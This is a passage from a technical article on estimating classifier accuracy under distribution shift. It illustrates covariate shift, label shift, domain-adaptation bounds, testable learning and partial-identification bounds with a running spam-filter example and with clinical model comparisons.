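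When inputs are continuous, almost no value appears in both samples, so we can't compare labels at the same input. The same labelling in both samples could then explain any difference between them, if it varied fast enough from one input to the next. Further assumptions can rule this out, such as requiring similar inputs to have similar label probabilities. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a closely related result in which only the variable held fixed, here the input, must be continuous, so it covers class labels.

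The difficulty disappears when the variable we condition on is discrete. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) notes that valid tests can then detect any fixed change with enough data. We can therefore use labels to test for covariate shift when the input records only whether an email has a link. We can test for label shift however complicated the input is, because we condition on the class, comparing spam in one dataset with spam in the other and doing the same for ordinary email. Label shift is therefore easier to refute than covariate shift, as it is with unlabelled data.

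Passing a test of covariate shift still doesn't prove that the assumption holds. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) develops such a test using labels from both distributions, and concludes only that methods based on the assumption "may be plausible" if the test doesn't reject it.

### Which labels help

More labels from the old server can't settle the question. In *Resolution Is Not Accessibility*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out what such labels can and can't do for classifiers of clothing images in two domains, one with upright images and the other with images rotated by 20 degrees. They measure each classifier's error rate in both domains, then ask how much it has changed since, on average across the two. They express each change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of error rate to accuracy, and assume that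 the squares of the two changes sum to at most L².

Suppose that all the new labels are for upright images, where nothing has changed. The change for rotated images could be L or −L, so the average change could be L/2 or −L/2, and the labels would look the same in both cases. Any estimate of the average must therefore have an expected error of at least L/2 in one of the cases, however many upright images we label. If L = 0.5, this minimum is 0.25. For a classifier that was wrong about 46% of rotated images, a change of 0.5 in either direction would mean an error rate of 34% or 58% on those images.

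With 100 labels split equally between the domains, the worst-case error was at most 0.237 for all three classifiers tested. That is only slightly below 0.25, the floor with upright labels alone, however many there are, but adding more labels from both domains would keep reducing the error. The floor also depends on the limit L, without which the error would be unbounded.

### How many labels the mail server needs

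If we know that one of the two assumptions is true, labeling about 125 randomly chosen emails from the new server is enough to tell 77% accuracy from 88%, with roughly a 5% chance of error each way. We choose label shift if the filter is right on more than about 83% of them.

We need far fewer labels if we label only emails without links. Of these, 87.5% are ordinary under covariate shift and 43.75% under label shift, a much wider gap than the one between the two accuracies. Fourteen labels are enough if we choose covariate shift when at least ten of the emails are ordinary and label shift otherwise. The chance of error is then about 2% if covariate shift holds and 3% if label shift holds.

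Labelling one email at a time can require even fewer labels. Tenzer and colleagues develop tests that measure evidence as the winnings of a gambler betting against a hypothesis, which lets an analyst stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their method also uses predictions for unlabelled inputs, but the principle works with labels alone. Each ordinary email without a link is twice as likely under covariate shift as under label shift, and each spam email without one is 4.5 times as likely under label shift as under covariate shift. We multiply these likelihood ratios and stop when the product favours either assumption by 20 to 1. Five ordinary emails in a row would be enough, as would two spam emails. The chance of choosing the wrong assumption is at most 5%, and the test needs fewer than ten labels on average.

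These small numbers all depend on one of the two assumptions being true. If instead 60% of the new server's emails with links are spam and 90% of those without links are ordinary, both assumptions are false and the filter's accuracy is 64.8%. Fourteen labelled emails without links would still point to covariate shift about 99% of the time, and we would report 77%, because we used the labels only to choose between the two assumptions.

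The 125 random labels don't have this weakness, because they measure the accuracy directly under any kind of shift. The standard error of their estimate is 3 to 4 percentage points. We would need nearly 700 labels for a 95% interval of 3 points either way. The labelled emails must be a random sample of the new server's email, so we couldn't use only those that users chose to report as spam.

### A guarantee for every class

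A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail almost always on one class. Han and colleagues calculate how many target labels are needed for prediction sets to reach 90% coverage in every class. Getting the thresholds for all K classes within ε of their ideal values takes a number of labels per class proportional to (log K)/ε², and K times as many in total. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels. They also prove that no method using a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate in the worst case.

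The method needs a minimum number of labels from a class before it can exclude that class from any prediction set. The largest of m scores from a class falls below the required threshold with probability 0.9ᵐ. With 60 classes and 95% confidence overall, that probability must be at most 0.05/120, which requires 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. Just above this minimum, at 79 labels per class, the prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, which lacks the joint guarantee. At 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

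Ordinary calibration also needs enough target labels to outperform thresholds based on source labels. In an action-recognition test with 60 classes, calibrating on 19 target labels per class gave average coverage of 75.7% for the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for the source-based thresholds. Target labels gave better results only when there were at least about 42 per class.

We need even more labels when some classes are rare and we can't choose which class to label. For the mail server's two classes, the minimum is 42 labels each. If only 10% of its email is ordinary, we would have to label about 420 emails to find 42 ordinary ones. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, the most common of which was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Each class needed at least 91 labels, and they drew 31,395 at random, an average of 91 per class. On average, 59% of the classes had too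 few.

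## Does similarity between source and target inputs guarantee accuracy?

When target labels are too expensive, people often check how much the inputs have changed instead. If the new server's email looks much like the old server's, the filter may work about as well there, but the similarity doesn't guarantee it. Learning theory gives a precise relationship between input similarity and accuracy, but it includes a term that depends on the target labels.

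### The classical bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a class H of classifiers, such as all filters that flag emails shorter than some cut-off. For every classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The distance d measures only the differences between source and target inputs that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs, is ½d. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) calls this kind of measure the discrepancy distance and extends it to other loss functions.

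The last term, λ, is the sum of source error and target error for h*, the classifier in H that makes this sum smallest. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the target than on the source, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound. Swapping source and target gives a matching lower limit, so the target error is within ½d + λ of the source error.

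We can estimate d from unlabelled inputs if H has a finite VC dimension, but we may need a lot of them. With a VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is 57 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each distribution, and 7 points with a million.

λ can't be determined from unlabelled inputs, however many there are. For the mail server, let H contain the four possible filters that see only whether an email has a link. The link filter and a filter that flags nothing disagree on exactly the emails with links, which are 60% of old emails and 84% of new ones, so ½d is 24 points. Under covariate shift, the link filter is wrong on 20% of old emails and 23% of new ones. No other filter in H has a lower total, so λ is 43%. The bound is then 20 + 24 + 43 = 87%, while the true error is 23%. Under label shift, λ is 32% and the bound is 76%, while the true error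 is 12%.

The bound is useless here because the link filter is h*, so λ already contains the error we want to know. It is more useful when we have independent reasons to think some classifier in H would do well on both servers. For example, if the source error is 2%, ½d is 3%, and λ is at most 1%, then the target error is at most 6%.

A large distance doesn't show that accuracy has fallen, either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that many large models work well on targets far from their training data, and that bounds like this one can be much too pessimistic for them.

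### Similar inputs with opposite labels

In their paper on impossibility theorems, Ben-David and colleagues prove that a better learning algorithm can't, in general, remove the need for a small λ, even under covariate shift.

The paper's main example uses points on a line, which we can replace with email lengths. Suppose every email on the old server has an odd number of characters and is ordinary, while every email on the new server has an even number and is spam. There are 1,000 odd lengths and 1,000 even ones, alternating and equally common. H contains the filters that flag emails shorter than a cut-off.

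Two such filters disagree on a range of lengths, and any range contains almost the same share of old and new emails, so ½d is only 0.1 percentage points. Using more lengths makes it as small as we like. Covariate shift holds too, because on both servers even-length emails are spam and odd-length ones aren't. But a filter trained on the old server flags at most the emails of the shortest length, so it is wrong about at least 99.9% of new emails. The bound still holds because λ is also 99.9%.

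The example lacks overlap. It would have overlap if each even length had a tiny probability on the old server, but a realistic labelled sample would probably still contain no even-length emails.

Ben-David and colleagues turn the example into two theorems. They prove that covariate shift is not enough for learning, even when combined with a small λ (the first theorem) or a small d (the second). For any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, some target labelling satisfies the theorem's two assumptions but gives the learned classifier an error of at least 50%, with probability at least one half. Like the earlier argument with two mail servers, the proofs compare two labellings of the target, here one all spam and one all ordinary. Both fit the source because the source and target share no inputs, and any classifier's errors under the two labellings add up to 100%.

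By the classical bound, a small d and a small λ together are enough. The paper calls covariate shift "in a sense irrelevant" because it can't replace either of these assumptions and adds nothing when both hold. The earlier calculation of 77% for the link filter is consistent with this, because it relied on overlap and on enough labelled emails of each kind as well as covariate shift.

### When reweighting helps and when it harms

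The same paper contains the two tasks mentioned earlier, where reweighting helps in one and hurts in the other. To put them in terms of email, suppose lengths from 0 to 1,000 words are equally common on the old server. Emails under 700 words or over 900 words are spam, and those in between are ordinary. Every email on the new server is 900 to 1,000 words long.

The best cut-off for the old server is 700 words, with a 10% error. Reweighting the old emails to match the new ones leaves only those over 900 words, which are all spam, so the reweighted filter flags everything. If long emails on the new server are spam, the reweighted filter is always right and the original is always wrong. If they are ordinary, the reverse is true. The training data are the same in both cases, and λ is small in both (20% and 10%).

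The example shows what happens when the covariate shift assumption fails, as it does in the second case. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that choosing weights to bring the source and target inputs closer together can increase λ by an arbitrary amount. The analyst may not notice, because λ is unobservable.

### Learning a classifier and assessing one

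The classical bound applies directly to assessment because it holds for every classifier in H, however we obtained it. The two impossibility theorems are about learning, but their paired labellings also limit what we can know about a fixed classifier. If its accuracy is A when all target emails are spam, it is 1 − A when they are all ordinary. These two targets are equivalent, so any estimate has an expected error of at least half the difference, |A − ½|, in one of them. This minimum is 50 percentage points for a filter that flags nothing. It is zero for a filter that flags exactly half of the new emails, even though no algorithm could reliably learn a good filter from the same data.

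The reweighting examples also apply here. For the filter with the 700-word cut-off, reweighting gives an estimated accuracy of 0% on the new server, which is correct in the first case and 100 percentage points too low in the second.

### Algorithms that may refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the algorithm decline to answer. It receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, then either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

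- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always refusing. It may still refuse after any change in the inputs, however harmless.

The target inputs can have any distribution. The assumption linking source and target is that, in the basic setting, one function in a known class labels both without error, so λ = 0. The algorithms also need the source inputs to have a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

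One of their techniques, the disagreement-region method, can be illustrated with a single score. Suppose a program gives every email a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and an unknown cut-off separates ordinary email from spam perfectly on both servers. In the old labelled data, the highest-scoring ordinary email has 49 and the lowest-scoring spam has 51. The cut-off must be between 49 and 51, so only emails with scores in that range are in doubt. If 1% of new emails are in that range, a filter with its cut-off at 50 is at least 99% accurate, even if the share of high-scoring emails has risen from 50% to 90%.

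The same method can bound the accuracy of a filter that someone else chose. If its cut-off is 60, and 8% of new emails score between 51 and 60, it is wrong about all of those and perhaps some of the emails in the gap, so its accuracy is between 91% and 92%. But if spammers on the new server have learned to write emails that score 40, the guarantee no longer holds, and we might not be able to tell from the scores alone.

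For inputs with more features, the paper studies halfspaces, which classify an input by comparing a weighted sum of its features with a threshold. The algorithm estimates the weights from source data, finds the inputs on which all halfspaces close to the estimate agree, and accepts if few target inputs fall outside that region. The algorithm is efficient when the threshold is zero. With other thresholds, nearly all the source examples may have the same label, which leaves too little information to find the weights.

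### Moment matching

The second technique compares moments, which are averages of products of features. The algorithm estimates all moments of the target inputs up to some degree and rejects if any differs noticeably from its source value. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. On the mail server, the first moment is the share of emails with links. It has risen from 60% to 84%, so the algorithm would reject.

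Matching moments help because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. Two polynomials that are close on the source are therefore also close on the target. The true labelling usually isn't a polynomial, but for many classes it lies between two polynomials at every input, and the average squared gap between them is small on the source. The labelling also lies between them on the target, and the gap stays small there because the moments match, so the fitted polynomial remains close to the true labels.

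For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, Klivans and colleagues combine the two methods. If the source contains enough examples of both classes, their algorithm recovers the weights. If almost all source examples have the same label, it predicts that label for every input and uses low-degree moments to check that the target inputs aren't unusually spread out in any direction. With d features, the algorithm takes time d^(O(log 1/ε)), compared with at least about d^(1/ε²) for moment matching alone.

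### What acceptance can't certify

If no function in the class labels both distributions perfectly, the upper bound on error becomes a multiple of λ plus ε. The general moment-matching theorem gives a bound of 32λ + ε, which is 96% plus ε when λ is 3%.

Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable if the class contains the opposite of each of its classifiers. Suppose the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, and consider two cases, one where the labels are unchanged and one where every label is flipped. Completeness requires the algorithm to accept in both cases, and it can't tell them apart. Its classifier must have almost no error in the first case, where λ = 0, so the same classifier is wrong almost everywhere in the second, where λ = 1. Acceptance is therefore no evidence that λ is small, although Klivans and colleagues describe the flipped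 labels as contrived.

Certification can also be far harder than learning, even with λ = 0. This is true of monotone functions of d yes-or-no features, where changing a feature from no to yes can never turn spam into ordinary email. For an error of at most 10% and large enough d, any algorithm of this kind needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples. That is about a trillion for 1,000 features, if the theorem applies at that size. The same bound holds for convex sets, which contain the line segment between any two of their points. Learning either class without certification takes time exponential in only roughly √d.

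Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, show that no statistical query algorithm (one that uses only approximate averages over the data) can learn a general halfspace in polynomial time unless each class makes up at least a fraction ε of the source. If the source is balanced in this way, the paper gives a much faster algorithm than the earlier one for intersections of halfspaces with zero thresholds, where an input is positive only if every halfspace labels it positive.

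### Certifying a classifier someone else trained

The algorithms described so far choose their own classifier. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) separates training from testing, so that a user can test a classifier h that a developer supplies. The test replaces d with a distance specific to h, defined as the largest increase, from source to target, in how often h disagrees with any one function f in the class. If this distance is at most ε, h's target error is at most its source error plus λ plus ε.

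The test bounds the increase by comparing source and target averages of h's answer multiplied by products of features. If f lies between two polynomials with a small average gap, these averages nearly determine how often h and f disagree. The average squared gap no longer has to be small, which allows much faster algorithms for some classes. For some geometric classes, the paper also gives tests that are guaranteed to accept a wide range of well-behaved targets, including some quite unlike the source.

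Stavropoulos replaces the source error and the distance with one observable quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error:

SMAE = maximum over f in H of ( P_t[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − P_s[y ≠ f(x)] )

The target error of any h is at most SMAE + λ. To see why, take f to be h*. On the target, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree, and their disagreement rate on the target is at most SMAE plus the source error of h*.

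For the link filter, the maximum comes from the filter that flags nothing. It disagrees with the link filter on 84% of new emails and is wrong about 50% of old ones, so SMAE is 34%. Using SMAE in place of the 20% source error and the 24-point distance lowers the bound from 87% to 77% under covariate shift and from 76% to 66% under label shift. This is a real improvement, but λ still makes both bounds too loose to use.

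Stavropoulos also shows that the number of examples needed to either learn a classifier with a small SMAE or refuse depends mainly on the function class's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its functions can fit random labels. More flexible classes therefore need more examples to certify.

### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from classification to predicting numbers with neural networks. The algorithm builds a set of features from both source and target inputs, then checks that the features' variances and correlations are similar in the source and target. If the algorithm accepts, its root mean square error on the target is at most the lowest source error in the class, plus λ, plus ε.

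For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, this takes polynomial time if the source inputs are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition. For deeper networks of a more general kind, the exponent in the running time doubles with each layer, so the result is far from practical for large modern networks. The target inputs can again be anything, but there must be a limit on how extreme the target labels can be, because otherwise a few very rare inputs with enormous true values could dominate the squared error.

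### Refusing single inputs

Rejecting a whole mail server because a few of its emails are unfamiliar is wasteful. In PQ learning, the algorithm instead outputs a classifier and a selector that decides which inputs to classify. The selector may refuse only a small share of source inputs, and at most a share ε of target inputs may be both accepted and misclassified. In the earlier QR-code example, the selector can refuse every email with a code and stay within the limit on refused source inputs.

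The selector can refuse any number of target inputs, so the guarantee can be weaker than it sounds. If ε is 5% and the selector accepts only 10% of new emails, half of the accepted emails could be misclassified.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that refusing single inputs is computationally no harder than refusing whole datasets when the source distribution can be anything. An algorithm that refuses a dataset has detected a difference between source and target. The proof turns that difference into a weak rule for guessing which of the two a single input came from, then combines many such rules to divide the inputs into regions. The resulting selector refuses any input in a region that consists almost entirely of target inputs.

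Known hardness results for PQ learning therefore apply to the original problem, even for halfspaces. This is why efficient algorithms need assumptions about the source distribution or some other help. For halfspaces, letting the algorithm request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target is enough.

The price of refusing single inputs rises quickly when λ isn't zero. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, split λ into h*'s source error, λ_s, and its target error, λ_t. Their algorithm repeatedly removes groups of inputs that are much more common in the target than in the source. If it may refuse a share η of source inputs, the share of target inputs that it accepts and misclassifies is at most

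λ_t + (λ_s + lowest source error in the class)/η + ε

If all three errors are 1%, the bound is 41% plus ε when the classifier may refuse 5% of source inputs, and 11% plus ε when it may refuse 20%.

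## How far can accuracy be bounded when an assumption is only roughly true?

Covariate shift requires that exactly 75% of emails with links are spam on the new server, as on the old one. Usually, a more realistic assumption is that the share has changed, but probably not by much. If we set a numerical limit on the change, we can calculate and report the full range of accuracies that are still possible.

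This approach is called partial identification. In *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026) trace it to Charles Manski's work from 1990 onwards and describe it as a trade-off between the strength of an assumption and the precision of the answer. The bounds from causal diagrams let some mechanisms change freely and held the others fixed, whereas here every label probability may change within a limit.

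### Limiting the change in the odds

On the old server, the odds that an email with a link was spam were 3 to 1, and the odds that an email without one was ordinary were 7 to 1. Suppose each may have changed by a factor of up to 2, in either direction. The odds for emails with links are then between 1.5 and 6 to 1, so between 60% and 85.7% of them are spam. By the same calculation, between 77.8% and 93.3% of emails without links are ordinary. The link filter does worst when both shares are at their lowest and best when both are at their highest:

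lowest accuracy = 0.84 × 0.600 + 0.16 × 0.778 = 63%

highest accuracy = 0.84 × 0.857 + 0.16 × 0.933 = 87%

For any classifier, let s(x) be the source probability that it is right on input x, and let Λ be the largest factor by which the odds of being right may change. Then

lowest accuracy = Σₓ p_t(x) · s(x) / [s(x) + Λ(1 − s(x))]

highest accuracy = Σₓ p_t(x) · Λs(x) / [Λs(x) + 1 − s(x)]

The range is sharp, meaning that every value in it is possible and no value outside it is. A server where 60% of emails with links are spam and 77.8% of those without are ordinary fits all the observations and respects the limit, and so does one at the other extreme. Moving both shares gradually from their lowest to their highest values produces every accuracy in between without ever breaking the limit. (The formulas need overlap, because s(x) is unknown for inputs the source never contained.)

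| Largest change in the odds | Spam among emails with links | Ordinary among emails without links | Filter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (covariate shift) | 75% | 87.5% | 77% |
| Factor of 1.25 | 71% to 79% | 85% to 90% | 73% to 81% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 67% to 82% | 82% to 91% | 69% to 83% |
| Factor of 2 | 60% to 86% | 78% to 93% | 63% to 87% |
| Factor of 3 | 50% to 90% | 70% to 95% | 53% to 91% |
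| Factor of 9 | 25% to 96% | 44% to 98% | 28% to 97% |
| No limit | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

The label-shift answer of 88% requires a factor of 9, because it raises the odds of spam among emails with links from 3 to 27. A range that allows for both covariate shift and label shift therefore has to run from 28% to 97%, which is close to useless. Much of that width comes from cases that neither assumption allows, in which the odds of spam rise ninefold for one kind of email and fall ninefold for the other. Factorizable joint shift, which is another assumption about the target, rules these cases out by requiring the same factor for both kinds. The range would then be 37% to 88%, or 65% to 84% with a limit of 2 instead of 9.

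The bounds also depend on what the factor limits. Asiaee and colleagues, who study how to apply clinical trial results to a new population, limit the change in each outcome's probability instead of its odds. If each probability can change by a factor of up to 2, ordinary email could rise from 25% to 50% of emails with links, and the filter's accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 88.5%.

More data will not narrow any of these ranges. In one simulation, Asiaee and colleagues made the trial larger while the usual assumption of unchanged outcomes was false. The ordinary confidence interval shrank and contained the true effect less and less often, while the sharp bounds stayed roughly the same width and still contained it.

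### Which of two classifiers is better?

The practical question is often whether to replace one classifier with another. If we again allow a factor of 2, the link filter's accuracy is between 63% and 87%, and the accuracy of a filter that flags everything is between 51% and 76%. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the link filter could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 35 points better.

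But the two filters give the same answer on every email with a link, so their accuracy can differ only on the 16% without links. If b is the share of ordinary email among these, the link filter's advantage is 0.16 × (2b − 1), which is between 9 and 14 points. The subtraction went wrong because it paired the link filter's worst case, in which only 60% of emails with links are spam, with the other filter's best case, in which 86% are, and these can't both be true of the same server.

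In *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) apply this idea to hospitals that must choose between two models before they know which of their own patients survive. They measure error by the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for death).

Take a group of patients for whom the current model predicts survival with probability q₀ and the candidate with probability q₁. If a share m of them survive, the candidate's Brier risk minus the current model's is

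2(q₁ − q₀)(c − m), where c is the midpoint between q₀ and q₁

so the model whose prediction is closer to m wins. Without a limit on how far survival may have changed, we can put m on the current model's side of the midpoint in every group, and the current model wins. We can equally put it on the candidate's side in every group, and the candidate wins. The hospital's data fit both cases. Unless the two models always make the same prediction, the data therefore can't show even which model is better, let alone by how much.

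Choi and colleagues then allow the log odds of survival in each group to change by at most γ in either direction. The difference in risk is linear in m, so its extremes occur at the highest or lowest m allowed in each group. The resulting range is sharp by the same argument as for the mail server. Each group contains patients with the same pair of predictions. This keeps the estimation simple, but γ must also cover any change in the mix of patients within a group.

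Bounding the two models' risks separately and then subtracting gives a wider range than bounding their difference directly whenever some patients have both predictions on the same side of 50%. If both models predict that a patient will probably survive, a higher survival rate lowers both risks, and subtracting separate bounds doesn't account for this shared change. The subtracted range is twice as wide as the direct range for predictions of 60% and 80%, and 41 times as wide for predictions of 90% and 92%.

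In simulations where the current model was better, the subtracted ranges were on average about 2.5 times as wide as the direct ones. With γ = 0.2, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 1.22, the direct method picked the better model in 25% to 84% of runs, depending on the sample size and on how many patients left the study early. Subtraction did so in 7% to 20%. The direct method picked the worse model in at most one in 1,000 runs, and its remaining runs were inconclusive. Its intervals also allow for sampling error and should have contained the full range 95% of the time, but they did so only 81% to 86% of the time when 70% of patients had incomplete follow-up.

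Choi and colleagues also tried the method on three pairs of real patient groups, two with breast cancer and one with Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer. They split each source dataset in 100 different ways. With γ = 0.2, the direct method favoured the candidate in 30, 11 and 8 of the splits, compared with 1, 0 and 0 for subtraction. Estimates from the outcomes recorded later favoured the candidate in every split, so they never contradicted the direct method. This agreement is limited support for the method, because one that always chose the candidate would have looked just as good.

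The real data also give some idea of how large the limit has to be. In 10 of the 12 main comparisons, the difference estimated from the later outcomes fell within the range once γ reached 0.3, a factor of 1.35. Another comparison needed 0.5, a factor of 1.65, and the last was still outside the range at 0.5. The last case could be due to a larger shift, sampling error, or a wrong model of survival in the source.

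### Using a second outcome as a bridge

Sometimes the target has no labels, but both the source and the target include a related outcome. Lee, Jeon and Yang (2026), in *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift*, call this outcome a bridge. Their motivating example has two groups of children from a US early childhood programme. Only the earlier group has kindergarten maths scores, but both took tests at the end of preschool. If preschool scores changed by more than the children's backgrounds explain, kindergarten scores probably changed too.

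The method splits the change in the unseen outcome into a part that the bridge can detect and a residual unrelated to the bridge. The data determine the size of the detectable part, given a model of how the two outcomes vary together. The analyst sets a limit only on the residual.

Accuracy is an average too, so the same idea applies to the mail server. Suppose both servers record which emails users delete unread. On the old server, users deleted 80% of spam with links and 20% of ordinary email with links, or 65% of all email with links. On the new server, they delete 83% of all email with links. Under the model, whatever changed multiplied the weight of spam and the weight of deleted emails by the same factor. Doubling the weight of spam and then doubling the weight of deleted emails reproduces the 83% and makes 90% of emails with links spam. If the residual may change the odds of spam by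 a further factor of 2, the share of spam among them is between 84% and 94%. The filter's accuracy is then between 85% and 93%, provided that 87.5% of emails without links are still ordinary. Without the deletion records, an analyst would have to allow a factor of 3 for the range to include 90%, and the range would then extend down to 50%.

With normally distributed scores, the width of the range has a simple formula:

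width = 2 · κ · σ · (1 − R²)

Here κ is the limit on the residual, σ is the outcome's standard deviation after accounting for the inputs, and R² is the share of the remaining variation that the bridge explains. A larger sample doesn't tighten the bound, but a bridge more closely related to the outcome does. In one simulation, the interval had to be 3.8 times as wide without the bridge to contain the true average reliably.

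Lee and colleagues then simulated targets that violated their model, setting the residual to zero so that a robust method should still have succeeded. The range still contained the truth in 94% of runs when only the shape of the outcome's distribution changed. That share fell to 0.3% in one case and 15% in another when the strength of the relationship between the bridge and the outcome changed. It fell to between 0.6% and 12% when the outcome became more or less variable without a matching change in the bridge, and to between 2% and 57% when an unrecorded influence on the outcome became less common. In every case, the central estimate was still closer to the truth than a covariate-shift estimate.

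The method did worse than the covariate-shift estimate when the bridges were faulty. Lee and colleagues added a measurement error of a fifth of a standard deviation to all three bridges in a target where nothing had really changed. The method treated the error as a real change, and its range contained the truth in only 34% of runs, while the covariate-shift estimate was correct on average. A test that compares the bridges with one another did not detect the error, because all three agreed. On the mail server, such an error could arise if new software recorded more emails as deleted. Lee and colleagues state that no data from the target can test the step from the bridge to the unseen outcome.

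### Searching for the worst simple labelling

Another way to limit the labelling is to assume that it isn't too complicated. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the fact that a classifier's error is its rate of disagreement with the true labels. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The critic is a simple linear function of the first network's features or outputs. They then assume that disagreement with the true labels rises no more from source to target than disagreement with the critic does, which gives

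target error ≤ source error + rise in disagreement with the critic

plus an allowance for sampling error.

Among critics that use only links, the one whose disagreement with the link filter rises most is the critic that flags nothing. Its disagreement rises by 24 points, as calculated for the classical bound, so the filter's error is at most 20% + 24% = 44%. This bound is correct under both covariate shift and label shift. But in the earlier case where the share of emails with links stayed at 60%, no critic's disagreement could rise, so the method would have given a minimum accuracy of 80% when accuracy had actually fallen from 80% to 20%.

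Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound. They defend the assumption by arguing that labels in real data aren't chosen to make a particular classifier fail, and that simple functions of a deep network's features often label shifted data well.

Across 11 image datasets, the bound held for every shift when the critic used the network's features, but it differed from the true error by 28 percentage points on average. Using only the network's outputs reduced the average gap to 15 points, but the bound then held 98.9% of the time. For networks trained to make source and target features similar, the bound held 75% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this drop because such training removes the differences that a critic needs.

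### Where can the limit come from?

Past shifts are the most direct source of a limit on the odds. A mail provider with labels from twenty earlier servers can calculate by what factor the odds moved on each. If the largest factor was 1.5, the table gives an accuracy between 69% and 83% for the new server, assuming it is no more unusual than the other twenty.

Without past labels, an expert can judge how much two similar cases might differ. Choi and colleagues give the example of clinicians who think the odds of survival for patients with the same predictions could differ by a factor of up to 1.25. Asiaee and colleagues suggest checking such judgements against a recorded variable, as a rough guide. In the earlier example with business and personal accounts, the odds that an email with a link was spam were 3 to 1 overall and 9 to 1 for personal accounts. An unrecorded difference as important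 as account type could therefore change the odds by a factor of 3, which gives a range of 53% to 91%.

The visible change in the inputs may also help bound accuracy. *Beyond Reweighting* analysed 680 psychology studies in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments. It measured, in standard deviations, how much participants' characteristics changed and how much results changed in ways those characteristics didn't explain. The unexplained change was usually smaller. If the same held for the mail server, where the share of emails with links rose by 0.49 standard deviations, the filter's accuracy would be between 58% and 96%.

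A plausible explanation for the pattern is that many small, random changes to a population should affect the variables we record and those we don't about equally. But the sites in these studies were trying to copy one another, and the paper warns against applying the result where someone deliberately changes who takes part. Spammers change their emails deliberately, so a mail provider has little reason to rely on the result.

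Unlabelled emails can't confirm the limit either, but assuming a limit is a weaker claim than the exact assumption, so it is more likely to be right, and the range shows how much depends on that assumption. An analyst can also avoid choosing a factor by reporting the tipping point, the smallest change that would overturn a conclusion. The link filter is at least 70% accurate unless the odds changed by a factor of more than 1.44. It beats a coin toss unless the factor is more than 3.4, and it beats the filter that flags everything unless the factor is more than 7. People who disagree about the new server can then discuss whether changes that large are plausible.

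Applying the limit to every kind of email is harder to defend than setting it at a factor of 2, because it rules out even a small group whose labels have reversed. If one kind of email went from 95% spam to 95% ordinary, its odds of being spam would change by a factor of 361. The analyst can allow for such a group, and letting 3% of email break the limit would widen the accuracy range by at most three percentage points at each end.

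## Why do estimators do well on benchmarks if the problem has no general solution?

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, and in the same paper they introduce a method that often does very well. On newly collected test images for ImageNet, a standard photograph-recognition task with 1,000 classes, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The two results are compatible because the theorem implies that every estimator fails on some target, while a benchmark averages an estimator's error over the targets its designers chose.

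Benchmark targets leave out the hardest cases. The impossibility proof compares two targets with the same inputs and different labels, but a benchmark gives each photograph only one label. Many benchmark targets are also just the original test photographs with blur, noise or some other corruption added, which leaves the labels and class frequencies unchanged. An estimator can do well on all of these if the classifier's confidence falls in step with its accuracy as the pictures get worse. The test sets also cover fewer kinds of shift than their number suggests. The 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet come from 19 corruptions at five strengths each.

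### What each estimator assumes

Every estimator is correct on some set of targets, and we can work out what those targets have in common. The table shows this for the usual methods, along with each method's accuracy estimate for the link filter on the new mail server.

| Estimator | What must hold on the target | Link filter's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The classifier is calibrated | 77% |
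| Matching to source class frequencies | Class frequencies are unchanged | 60% |
| Disagreement between training runs | The runs are calibrated as a group | Depends on the other runs |
| Regression on dataset statistics | Accuracy follows the same trend as in earlier shifts | 77% or 88% |
| Thresholded confidence | Its two kinds of mistake balance | 72% |

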